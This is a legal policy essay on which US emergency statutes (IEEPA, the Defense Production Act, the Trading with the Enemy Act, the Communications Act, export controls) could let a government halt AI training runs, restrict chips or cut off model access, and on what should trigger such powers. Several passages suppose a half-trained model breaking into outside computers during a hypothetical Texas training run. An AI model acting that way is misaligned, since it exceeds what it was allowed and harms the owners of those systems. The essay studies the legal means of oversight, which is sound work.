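# Emergency Economic Powers over AI Compute, Chips and Model Access: What Should Trigger Them

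## Emergency triggers, compute, chips and model access: the basics

Emergency economic powers are legal powers to direct, block, ration or take over private economic activity in exceptional conditions. Most governments have some. American presidents used theirs to freeze foreign property in 1940 and to make companies produce face masks and ventilators on a government timetable in 2020. Congress wrote most of these laws long before anyone trained a large AI model, but their language is broad. Lawyers and officials now ask whether a government could use them, for example, to halt a dangerous training run or cut off public access to a model.

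Every law that grants emergency economic powers sets a condition, called the trigger, that must be met before anyone may use them. The trigger may be a war, or just an official's signed statement that national defence calls for the order. If it isn't met, the official has no power to issue the order, however sensible, and a company can ask a court to throw it out. Arguments about AI regulation mostly concern what an order would do to a company, rather than what must be true before an official may sign one.

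### Four kinds of trigger

War is the plainest trigger. Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, as worded in the US Code, lets the President block or take over property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, but only during "the time of war". Until 1977, a declared emergency was also enough. Congress then removed that option, and any new use of the power has since required a war.

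Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President may declare a national emergency, which unlocks powers in other statutes. The Act does not define "national emergency". Presidents most often invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers dealings with a foreign element. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, lists IEEPA as the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 declared emergencies. IEEPA requires, in US Code section 1701, that the threat be "unusual and extraordinary" and come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. If a California company trains a model in the state and loses control of it there, most people would call that an emergency, but the foreign-source requirement makes IEEPA hard to apply.

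Some powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), need only an official finding, which is a formal statement that the facts a statute requires are present. Under the DPA's first title, the President may change the priority of private contracts when he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the US Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* directs agencies to write rules for both emergency and non-emergency conditions. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to ordinary buyers. In March 2020 President Trump made both findings for medical supplies in one sentence of an executive order. A national emergency was already in force, but the DPA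 did not require one.

Finally, Congress can write the danger into the statute itself. The nearest existing example is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which grants a standing power that can be used without any declaration. The statute lists the uses of exported goods that the controls are meant to prevent, including terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department keeps the lists of controlled items and of foreign buyers of concern. The example is imperfect because the same passage also names carrying out American foreign policy as a purpose, which covers nearly anything. A tighter version for AI would name something measurable, such as a training run above a fixed size or a model that fails a specified test.

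### Chips, compute and model access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To train one, a developer performs an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text, code and other data. These operations gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Each operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the training run. Compute is the computing capacity used to perform the operations. Model access is the ability to use the finished model or obtain its weights.

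The Institute for Law & AI sorts possible controls by what they target: AI hardware, the creation of models, or the spread of models. The distinction matters because different companies control each target.

Very few companies supply AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the market leaders, and contract manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan, make them. Customs officers can count chips, and a government can restrict the seller overnight. On 26 August 2022 the US Commerce Department sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company. From then on, Nvidia needed a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia. Customers can keep using the chips they already have, so a shortage affects finished models only months or years later.

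Training compute belongs to whoever runs the data centre, which is often a cloud company renting out machines and sometimes the AI developer. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, so compute is the only target that lets a government stop a training run already under way. But the company may know who the customer is and how much it is billed without knowing what it is training. For this reason, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that providers verify their foreign customers and report large training runs.

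A developer controls access to its model as long as the weights stay on servers it owns or rents. Users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can close their accounts in minutes, faster than any other limit works. This control is also the easiest to lose permanently, because once somebody publishes or steals the weights, an order to the developer has no effect on copies held on other machines. American export rules also mostly do not apply to published software.

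### One training run, four places to stop it

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California wants to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. It will rent 100,000 chips from a cloud company, which will buy them and install them in a data centre in Texas. Each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so together they perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and the training run takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The model will then be tested and released.

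The chip sale comes about a year before training begins. An export control (a rule that requires a licence to send goods or technology abroad, or to release technology to foreign nationals) would not stop this sale, because both the seller and the buyer are American. If the data centre were abroad, the sale would be an export, and the Commerce Department could hold it up. For a domestic sale, the government would need some other power, such as a Defense Production Act order that puts the Pentagon's chip purchases ahead of everyone else's. Limits on chips mostly delay training. If the Pentagon takes half the chips, for example, the developer can still train its model, but the run lasts 232 days instead of 116.

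An order could also forbid the cloud company to serve the developer. IEEPA would cover their contract if the developer were foreign. If both companies were American, the government would have to identify a foreign interest in the property, and there may not be one. The developer might also look for another provider. If it had bought its own chips, there would be no cloud contract to block.

On day 60, a little over half of the run's arithmetic is done. An order to the data centre would stop the run that day. This is the most direct of the four interventions and the most expensive if the government is wrong. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. The order also might not prevent the model from being completed, because developers save copies of the weights as they train, and anyone holding a saved copy could finish training it elsewhere.

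Release is the last point at which the government could step in, with an order that keeps the model off the market or restricts it to certain users. Export rules cover more than sending goods abroad, since showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and so can posting non-public data on the internet. Courts in the 1990s struck down export rules on publishing encryption software as a breach of free speech, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks the government's case for restricting weights may be stronger because humans can't read them. By release, the weights already exist, so the developer's staff can keep using the model and a thief can take it. An order against release comes too late if the danger lies in what the model does inside the company that built it.

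### Orders that restrict and orders that compel

Some orders restrict activity by stopping a sale, blocking a transaction or requiring a licence. Others compel a company to supply a product or to serve the government before its other customers. A government worried about an AI model will usually want to restrict it, while one that wants the model for its army will want to compel the company to supply it. A statute may allow only one kind of order, or both with different triggers.

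Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is an example. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes it as a set of presidential powers for "wartime" or a "national emergency", which is a fair outline, but the text in the US Code sets different triggers for different powers. The President may compel telephone and other carriers to give defence messages priority only while the United States is at war. He may close radio stations and certain devices even in peacetime, if he proclaims a threat of war, a disaster or any other national emergency. It is doubtful that a data centre could count as one of those "devices". The Institute for Law & AI finds the argument conceivable but thinks it is unlikely to be used.

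IEEPA, by contrast, puts all its powers in one list. The US Code's *Presidential authorities* allows the President to "direct and compel" as well as "prevent or prohibit" if a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", but lawyers do not know whether the exemption covers model weights.

The DPA mostly gives the government power to compel. Its main instrument is the priority order, which a company must accept and fill before its other work. The Act also provides for allocation, the power to decide how materials, services and facilities are distributed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get more goods made. Neither instrument is a power to forbid, but both can keep chips from other buyers. The US Code lists diverting materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defence among the Act's purposes,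 and chips diverted to the Pentagon would not be available to the Californian developer. The Institute for Law & AI imagines officials allocating chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, which would amount to a licence. It calls this use unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely. Under export control law, by contrast, the President can stop a shipment but cannot make anyone produce or deliver a chip.

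Title VII of the DPA does not fit neatly on either side. The US Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President demand information from a company and inspect its premises without stopping its work. Title VII also provides for voluntary agreements among competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under those agreements. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war* reports that this provision was used for munitions in June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on a pace for increasing the size of training runs, which they might otherwise avoid discussing for fear of an antitrust case.

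### The main American statutes

| Statute | Trigger | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Trading with the Enemy Act (1917), section 5(b) | A time of war | War |
| Communications Act (1934), section 706 | A war, a threat of war or a proclaimed national emergency, depending on the power | War or declared emergency |
| IEEPA (1977) | A declared national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or largely from abroad | Declared emergency |
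| DPA (1950), Title I: priority orders and allocation | The President deems the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence | Official finding |
| DPA (1950), Title VII: demands for information | The President judges the information necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act | Official finding |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | No war, emergency or declaration; the statute lists the purposes and dangers | Danger defined in the statute |

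### Too high or too low

A legislature can set a trigger too high. Suppose war were the only lawful ground for stopping the training run in Texas, and on day 60 an official learned that the half-trained model was breaking into outside computers. She could not lawfully order the run stopped. She would have to wait, or act without authority and hope the courts did not intervene quickly.

A trigger can also be too easy to meet. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes the Act as a general-purpose tool with which administrations of both parties subsidise favoured industries under an ever-wider idea of national defence. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would dislike such a law on principle. But the Institute for Law & AI, which ranks the Act among the more promising bases for AI oversight, also records that Congress has repeatedly expanded the Act's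 definition of national defence. If that definition is wide enough, a president can steer chips to one AI company and away from its rival at will, and courts will find it hard to rule that the condition was not met. What should have to be true before a government may stop a training run, hold back chips or close off a model, and who should have to show it?

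## Powers that require a war: the 1952 steel seizure and the statutes still in force

The oldest answer to what should trigger emergency economic powers is war. In the leading American case, however, a President seized steel mills during a war to supply the troops fighting it, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

### Truman and the steel mills

The Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) arose from a labour dispute between the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union, which failed to agree on new contracts in late 1951. President Harry Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, whose proposal the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of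 the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman told Congress about the seizure the next morning and wrote again twelve days later that it could reject his course of action, but Congress did nothing.

The companies sued, but they barely contested the emergency. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that 84% of the national output of certain alloy steels went into military goods. Ammunition took 35% of another form of steel, and four-fifths of that ammunition was going to Korea. Truman had also proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950, but no statute authorized him to seize steel mills on those grounds. Two statutes did allow the government to take property under certain conditions, and its lawyers admitted that it had not met them. They called the seizure procedure in one of the two, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". They argued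 that Truman's executive authority and his position as Commander in Chief gave him an "inherent power" to avert a catastrophe.

The Court rejected this on 2 June by 6 votes to 3, according to Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him this one. Black said that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for legislators, even in wartime. He also counted it against Truman that Congress had considered and rejected this kind of seizure power in 1947. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, thought the ruling left the President helpless when only he could act in time. Vinson was willing to assume that judges may check whether an emergency is real, and he saw no reason to doubt this one. Truman lost despite a real war, a proclaimed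 emergency and good evidence, because Congress had given him no power he could use in those circumstances.

Most later argument about the case starts from a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had once been a legal adviser to a President. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
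2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already provided three ways to deal with such a problem, including seizing a plant that refused compulsory government orders, and Truman had used none of them.

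### An order to stop training, with no statute behind it

Suppose that on day 60 of the training run in Texas, the President orders the data centre to shut it down. He cites his duty to protect the country and his command of the armed forces, but no statute.

The President cannot rely on Jackson's first category, because Congress has authorised nothing. Government lawyers would argue for the second, on the grounds that Congress has not legislated on halting training runs and that the President is only forbidding an activity, whereas Truman took possession of the mills. The developer's lawyers would argue for the third. Jackson found that Congress had not left the seizure of private property an open field, and he did so without asking whether it had legislated about steel strikes in particular. On the same approach, the developer's lawyers could point out that Congress has written several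 laws on government control of private industry, each with its own conditions, and that the President has bypassed all of them.

The developer has the better argument but could still lose. The three policies that Jackson relied on all concerned taking property, so a plain order to stop might stay in his second category, where the outcome would depend heavily on the facts. A judge would probably give the President more leeway if the half-trained model were breaking into outside computers than if officials merely feared what it might do once finished. Black's majority opinion leaves the President less room because it requires authority from a statute or a constitutional clause in every case.

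Even an unlawful order could have most of its effect before a court struck it down. In 1952 a district judge ruled for the steel companies 22 days after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended his ruling the same day, and the final decision came 55 days after Truman's order. On that timetable the Texas data centre would stay idle until day 115, one day before the run would have finished, at a cost of about $264 million in rent. The developer might not recover that money. Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could get compensation when officials took their property unlawfully.

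### The war powers that Congress did grant

Jackson did not object to emergency powers in themselves. He pointed out that in 1939 the Attorney General had listed 99 statutory grants of power that took effect only in a war or a proclaimed emergency. Several such grants are still in force, and five could matter for AI.

| Power | Wording of the trigger | Who decides that the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
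| Trading with the Enemy Act, section 5(b): control of property with a foreign interest | "During the time of war" | The text names nobody |
| IEEPA, section 1702(a)(1)(C): confiscation | The United States must be in "armed hostilities", or a foreign state or foreign citizens must have attacked it | The text names nobody for the hostilities; the President determines who took part |
| Communications Act, section 706(c): radio | "war or a threat of war, or a state of public peril or disaster", another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | The President, who proclaims the war or emergency |
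| Communications Act, section 706(d): wire | "a state or threat of war involving the United States" | The President, by proclamation |
| Title 10, section 4882: manufacturing | "In time of war or when war is imminent" | The text names nobody |

Section 5(b) gives the President the broadest power, because a foreign country or national need only have "any interest" in the property. The wording, printed in the US Code's *War and National Defense*, is not limited to enemies. It would cover a data centre owned by an investor from a friendly country and a foreign laboratory's contract with an American cloud company. A contract between two American companies raises the same difficulty as it does under IEEPA.

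It is harder to tell whether section 5(b) covers model weights, because the section, like IEEPA, exempts "informational materials." Congress excluded certain export-controlled items from that exemption, but it defined them by reference to two provisions that it repealed in 2018.

The confiscation clause is much narrower. IEEPA's ordinary powers let the President freeze foreign property but not take ownership of it. The clause, in the US Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, lets him take ownership during a declared national emergency, but only from a foreign person, organisation or country that he determines "has planned, authorized, aided, or engaged in" the hostilities or attacks. If a foreign group attacked American hospitals with the help of an AI model, he could confiscate servers that it owned in Texas and perhaps its copy of the weights, but not the property of the American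 company that built the model. The word "armed" applies to the hostilities and not to the attack, so a serious cyberattack might be enough, though a court could read the two terms together and require something closer to war.

In the Communications Act, Congress gave radio and wire different triggers. The radio power, as set out in the US Code's *Telecommunications*, does not really require a war, but it is of little use over AI. Apart from radio stations, the President may close only devices that emit radio waves and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress added that limit in 1951 because it worried that enemies would navigate by American signals. Computers emit some radio waves, but aircraft don't navigate by them.

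The wire power fits a data centre better, and it does require a war or the threat of one. Congress added it in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. The President may close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed. A data centre that answers users' requests over fibre-optic cables could plausibly be such a facility, in which case he could cut off public access to a model. The power fits training less well, because the chips mostly do arithmetic inside the building. A court could decide that Congress meant telephone exchanges and telegraph offices, and that the President may cut the cables but not shut down or remove the chips.

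If the wire power did cover data centres, it might also let the President license them. The Justice Department once advised that, since the President could take over radio stations, he could also take the milder step of blocking particular messages that harmed national security. By the same reasoning, a President who could close a data centre could let it stay open on conditions, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

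The President can start using section 706 without asking Congress, as JURIST stresses, but Congress limited how long the wire power lasts. It expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the President. The penalties, which are also old, include a maximum fine of $5,000 for a company that disobeys, unless it meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The 100,000 chips in Texas cost that much in about 90 seconds. Individuals also risk a year in prison, which executives would take more seriously than the fine.

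The manufacturing power, in the *Armed Forces* title of the US Code, lets the President order goods from any company that makes them or could make them, and the company must fill his order before all others. If it refuses, or won't charge what officials consider a reasonable price, he may seize its plant and pay rent for it. Refusal can also bring up to three years in prison. The power plainly covers chip factories in the United States, but it doesn't reach the Taiwanese factories that make most AI chips. Data centres and cloud services aren't manufacturing plants in the usual sense. The government could try to order a finished model as a "necessary product", though Congress would not have had models in mind when it wrote about arms and ammunition. The government could not use this power to forbid a training run, but it could slow one by buying up chips.

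### Is the fighting with Iran a war?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a military operation that killed Iran's supreme leader, *Iran attacks prompt renewed push in Congress over war powers* (Jacobson, 2026) reported the next day. Congress had not declared war. It has not done so since World War II, according to *Fight over Trump's Iran war powers comes after a long stretch* (WTOP News, 2026).

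President Trump had a reason to avoid the word "war", because the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a President to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them, with a possible 30-day extension. The day before the deadline he told reporters, "I don't call it a war", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "We are not at war". Common Dreams, an outlet strongly opposed to the operation, reports both remarks in *'It Needs to End. Now'* (2026). The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?* reports that the White House then declared that a ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, although attacks and a blockade of Iranian ports continued. Common Dreams' *House Again Votes to Stop Trump's Iran War* counts at least 18 American troops dead by late July, the 145th day of the operation.

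The five triggers give different results on these facts. Section 5(b) is the most doubtful. The government could quote Jackson, who accepted that a state of war may exist without a declaration, but its opponents could quote the President and the Speaker. They could also point to the Act's definition of "enemy", which the *1994 US Code* (1994) ties to a nation "with which the United States is at war", although section 5(b) doesn't use that term. Congress passed the Act during a declared war and narrowed section 5(b) in 1977, so a judge would have good grounds for requiring more than a bombing campaign to trigger it.

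The bombing would count as "armed hostilities" under the confiscation clause, regardless of what anyone called it. The White House's claim that hostilities had ended would make the clause harder to use later. But the government could still rely on the clause's other condition, "has been attacked", because Iran had attacked American forces and that condition has no time limit.

The remaining triggers are even easier to meet. A ceasefire that may collapse is a "threat of war", so the President could proclaim such a threat and use the wire power while still denying that the country was at war. He could similarly argue that war was "imminent" and place compulsory orders with manufacturers. He could use the radio power under almost any interpretation.

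The President could use the wire power against an AI company that has nothing to do with Iran. The confiscation clause limits him to the property of those who took part in the fighting, but the wire power requires only that he consider the closure necessary for national security and defence. A President who wanted to shut down an AI developer for other reasons could use a distant conflict to do it, and the developer would have to persuade a judge to question the President's opinion about national security.

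### The argument for requiring a war, and its weak point

Wars are rare and visible to everyone. By WTOP News's count, Congress has declared war on 11 nations in five wars since the founding, and each time the President had to ask for the declaration and win a vote. If emergency orders required a war, a developer would almost never face one and would know when it could. Justice Jackson suspected that the framers had left out a general emergency power because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His example was Germany between the wars, where the President could suspend individual rights on his own authority if he found public order in danger. German governments invoked that power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler used it to end those rights permanently.

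Section 5(b) has the longest record of how a war-only rule has worked in practice. Congress limited it to wartime in 1917. On 9 March 1933, during a banking panic, Congress extended it to any national emergency that the President declared, and approved everything he and the Treasury Secretary had done under it since 4 March. In April 1940, 20 months before the United States entered World War II, President Roosevelt used it to freeze foreign property. Congress restored the wartime limit in 1977 but let existing uses continue if the President renewed them each year. One of these uses, controls on North Korea, rested on the emergency Truman declared on 16 December 1950, which he also cited when he seized the steel mills. President George W. Bush ended those controls in June 2008, more than 57 years after Truman's declaration.

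The 1977 law limiting section 5(b) to wartime has held, and a defender of war-only triggers could cite that as support. But Congress created IEEPA in the same law, and presidents have used it to meet their peacetime needs. Without IEEPA, the pressure to loosen section 5(b) again would have been much greater.

Undeclared wars are a bigger problem for the rule. If "war" means a war that Congress has declared, the power would have been unusable in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. If it means fighting, the President can meet the condition himself by ordering an attack. Jackson wrote that no doctrine would seem to him more "sinister and alarming" than one that let a President enlarge his control over the country by sending its forces abroad. Words such as "threat" and "imminent" make the condition even easier to meet, because the President need not order an attack.

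Congress also has trouble taking the power back. In June 2026 both chambers passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw from the hostilities with Iran, the first such resolution to pass both chambers since the 1973 law. Opponents said it had no legal force because Trump could not sign or veto it. The conflict was still going on in late November, when Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, saw no direct way to end it, even after the Democrats' election victory. The provision that lets Congress end the wire power early depends on the same kind of resolution, so an AI company could not count on it.

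A declared war is hard to invent because Congress has to vote for it. A legislature could require that vote without requiring a war. Jackson described a French version, the "state of siege", in which only parliament could grant the emergency powers and parliament could end them. A similar AI statute would let Congress activate a power to halt training after an accident or a theft of weights, even with no foreign enemy involved. But a vote takes time. Congress needed only a few days in 1933, but it did nothing in the eight weeks between Truman's order and the Court's ruling. Officials may have only hours to respond to a model that is already breaking into outside computers.

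## National emergency powers after the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling

A President can declare a national emergency in a day, without asking Congress, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) then gives him wide power over dealings with foreigners. In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. The Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling left the Act's other powers in place, and the justices' reasons suggest how they would treat an order about AI.

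### How a President uses IEEPA

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) sets out the main steps, and the US Code supplies the details.

1. The President declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. He sends the declaration to Congress, publishes it and names the statutes he intends to use.
2. He identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to national security, foreign policy or the economy. He can use IEEPA only against that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.
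3. He chooses what to do. He may investigate a transaction, block it while the investigation lasts, regulate it, direct or compel it, nullify or void it, and prevent or prohibit it.
4. He applies the order to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Treasury Department regulations count contracts and services as property, so a foreign company's lease on American chips would qualify.

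Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs in IEEPA and 11 kinds of dealing to which they apply, such as use, transfer and exportation. Combined, they give the President 99 possible actions. He can take ownership of property only if the country is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. Anyone who wilfully breaks an IEEPA order risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

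An emergency lapses after a year unless the President publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. He can renew it any number of times. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in another case that Congress cannot undo executive action that way, and in 1985 Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the President can veto. A President will rarely sign a resolution ending an emergency he declared, so in practice Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency over the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him,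 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, thought this view was too pessimistic. He pointed out that Congress approves most spending every year and that either chamber can refuse the money needed to carry out an order. Refusing money could seriously threaten a tariff, because customs officers must collect it every day. It would be less effective against an order telling a cloud company to cut off a customer, because the company carries out most of the order itself and obeys for fear of prosecution.

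### The tariff case

Trump had declared emergencies over two foreign threats, drug trafficking and the trade deficit. He responded to drug trafficking with a 25% tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a 10% tariff on most Chinese goods. For the trade deficit, he imposed a tariff of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. He then changed the rates repeatedly. In April 2025 he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%.

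Small businesses and 12 states sued. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but suspended their own rulings, so the government kept collecting them (Howe 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*). Howe reports a 2025 estimate that the total was more than $200 billion. The final decision came 324 days after Trump announced the worldwide tariffs, while the steel companies had waited 55 days in 1952. If a President used IEEPA to stop the 116-day training run in Texas and the courts took as long to rule as they did on the tariffs, the data centre could stand idle for almost three times the run's planned length.

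The Court ruled 6–3 against the President. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts on the facts, Congress's power to tax and the wording of IEEPA (Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B). Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the rest (Parts II-A-2 and III), where Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine.

The government's case rested on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation". The majority answered that Congress has given many agencies power to "regulate", but the government could not name one statute in which that included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates the trading of securities but cannot tax it. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually adds limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for up to 150 days. IEEPA also lets the President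 "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading of the word would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. None of the other verbs that IEEPA uses to grant powers lets the President raise money.

Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, replied that tariffs are one of the oldest ways of regulating imports. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and a court upheld it under the words "regulate" and "importation" in the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress then copied into IEEPA. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a President may now block every import from China but may not charge a $1 tariff on any of them. Roberts thought that one ruling from a specialised appeals court was not enough to settle what the words mean, and that a tariff differs from a ban "in kind, not degree" because it raises revenue.

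### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine is a rule for reading statutes that applies when the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance, especially one that nobody had found in an old law before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the executive must then show "clear congressional authorization", and a merely possible reading of vague words isn't enough. In 2023 the Court used the doctrine to stop the Biden administration from cancelling $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules.

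Government lawyers asked for an exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes. Roberts refused, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the 1952 steel seizure case that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies. He also refused an exception for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary statutory interpretation led to the same answer. Kavanaugh accepted the doctrine in general but argued that the Court had never applied it to foreign affairs.

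Only three justices, including Roberts himself, supported the part of his opinion that applied the major questions doctrine, so that part does not bind later courts. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, made up of the three dissenters and the three who do not use it at all. But Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett and the three dissenters all accept the doctrine in domestic cases. A President who used a vague old statute to control American AI developers would therefore face six justices likely to demand clear authorisation, though he would have an easier time with an order aimed at foreign customers.

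### What the Court left open

The ruling's biggest gap concerns the emergency declaration itself. The government claimed that courts cannot review a President's decision that an emergency exists. Roberts cited this claim as a reason to doubt that Congress had meant to let a President impose unlimited tariffs just by declaring an emergency, but he did not say whether the claim was right. The challengers also argued that trade deficits were not an "unusual and extraordinary" threat. The majority did not discuss this argument, and Kavanaugh called it insubstantial.

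Lower courts have usually declined to question emergency declarations. If the Supreme Court agreed with them, the President could meet the trigger just by signing a declaration, and an AI company would have to rely on the limits on what he may do afterwards. One limit is that the order must "deal with" the declared threat. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down the tariffs imposed over drug trafficking because taxing lawful goods pressured foreign governments but did not deal with the trafficking directly. The Supreme Court did not say whether it agreed with that reasoning.

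The Court also declined to define the limits of the power to "regulate" imports, beyond excluding tariffs. It did not decide how the government should refund the tariffs it had collected. It also did not rule on the challengers' broadest argument, that Congress could not have delegated such an open-ended power even explicitly. Kavanaugh warned that accepting this argument would also endanger asset freezes and embargoes.

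### Four AI orders

Suppose the President declares an emergency because foreign governments and criminals are using American AI to break into computer systems, and his lawyers draft four orders.

| Order | Threat from abroad | Action allowed by IEEPA | Foreign interest in the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers may not rent American compute | Yes | Yes, prohibiting a transaction | Yes, the customer's contract |
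| Exporters must pay a fee on every AI chip | Yes | No, the fee is a tax | Yes, the buyer's contract |
| Foreign users may not have access to a named model | Yes | Yes, unless the exemption for information applies | Probably, the user's account |
| No American company may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP | Doubtful | Yes, if the other conditions are met | Usually none |

The ban on renting compute is the safest of the four. Roberts gave prohibiting transactions as an example of what the verbs in IEEPA allow, and presidents have done it for decades. The ban's weakness is that it also covers customers with no obvious link to foreign hacking. A Danish hospital that rents American servers to schedule operations could argue that cutting it off does not "deal with" the threat. An order limited to large training runs, or to customers who hide their identity, would answer most of that objection.

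IEEPA does not authorise the chip fee, and Congress could not authorise it either, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports. Calling it a licence fee would not help much. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo rather than their use of the harbour. A charge that only covered the cost of processing licences might survive, but a percentage of the chip's price would not. Kavanaugh's complaint applies here as well, since the President could use IEEPA to ban the same exports outright or limit their number. The ruling therefore barely limits his power to reduce the number of chips reaching foreign hackers, though it is an obstacle if he wants a share of the sales.

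The cap on domestic training has the opposite problem. The verb "prohibit" covers it easily, but it doesn't fit IEEPA's foreign conditions. The President might give the threat a foreign source by arguing that foreign spies will steal any model the Texas developer produces, but he would still have to find a foreign interest in the property. A foreign shareholder in the developer has an interest in his shares, but it's less clear that he has one in the company's training run. Six justices would probably also require clear authorisation, because the cap would cover a whole domestic industry and no President has used the statute that way.

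The President's lawyers might try to reach the same result through imports. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and a foreign seller has an interest in them until the sale is complete. The President could admit new chips only for companies that promised to stay under the cap. Kagan accepted that "regulate" covers import quotas and quarantines, and Kavanaugh would treat foreign trade as foreign affairs even when an order has large effects at home. But this condition would go further than a quota, because it would control what an American company did with its chips for years after they entered the country. The Court left room to argue about whether the power to regulate imports extends that far. Even if it does, the condition would not apply to the 100,000 chips already in Texas.

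### The exemption for information

The legality of an order restricting foreign access to a model would probably depend on section 1702(b) of title 50 of the US Code. Under that section, the President may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. A separate exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

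The best-known test of the exemption began in August 2020, when Trump invoked IEEPA against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, on the grounds that China could use it to collect Americans' data. The Commerce Department then announced that it would bar app stores from offering TikTok and, from November, American companies from hosting its data or carrying its traffic. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to take effect. On 30 October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the hosting ban in a case brought by people who made videos for the app. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December.

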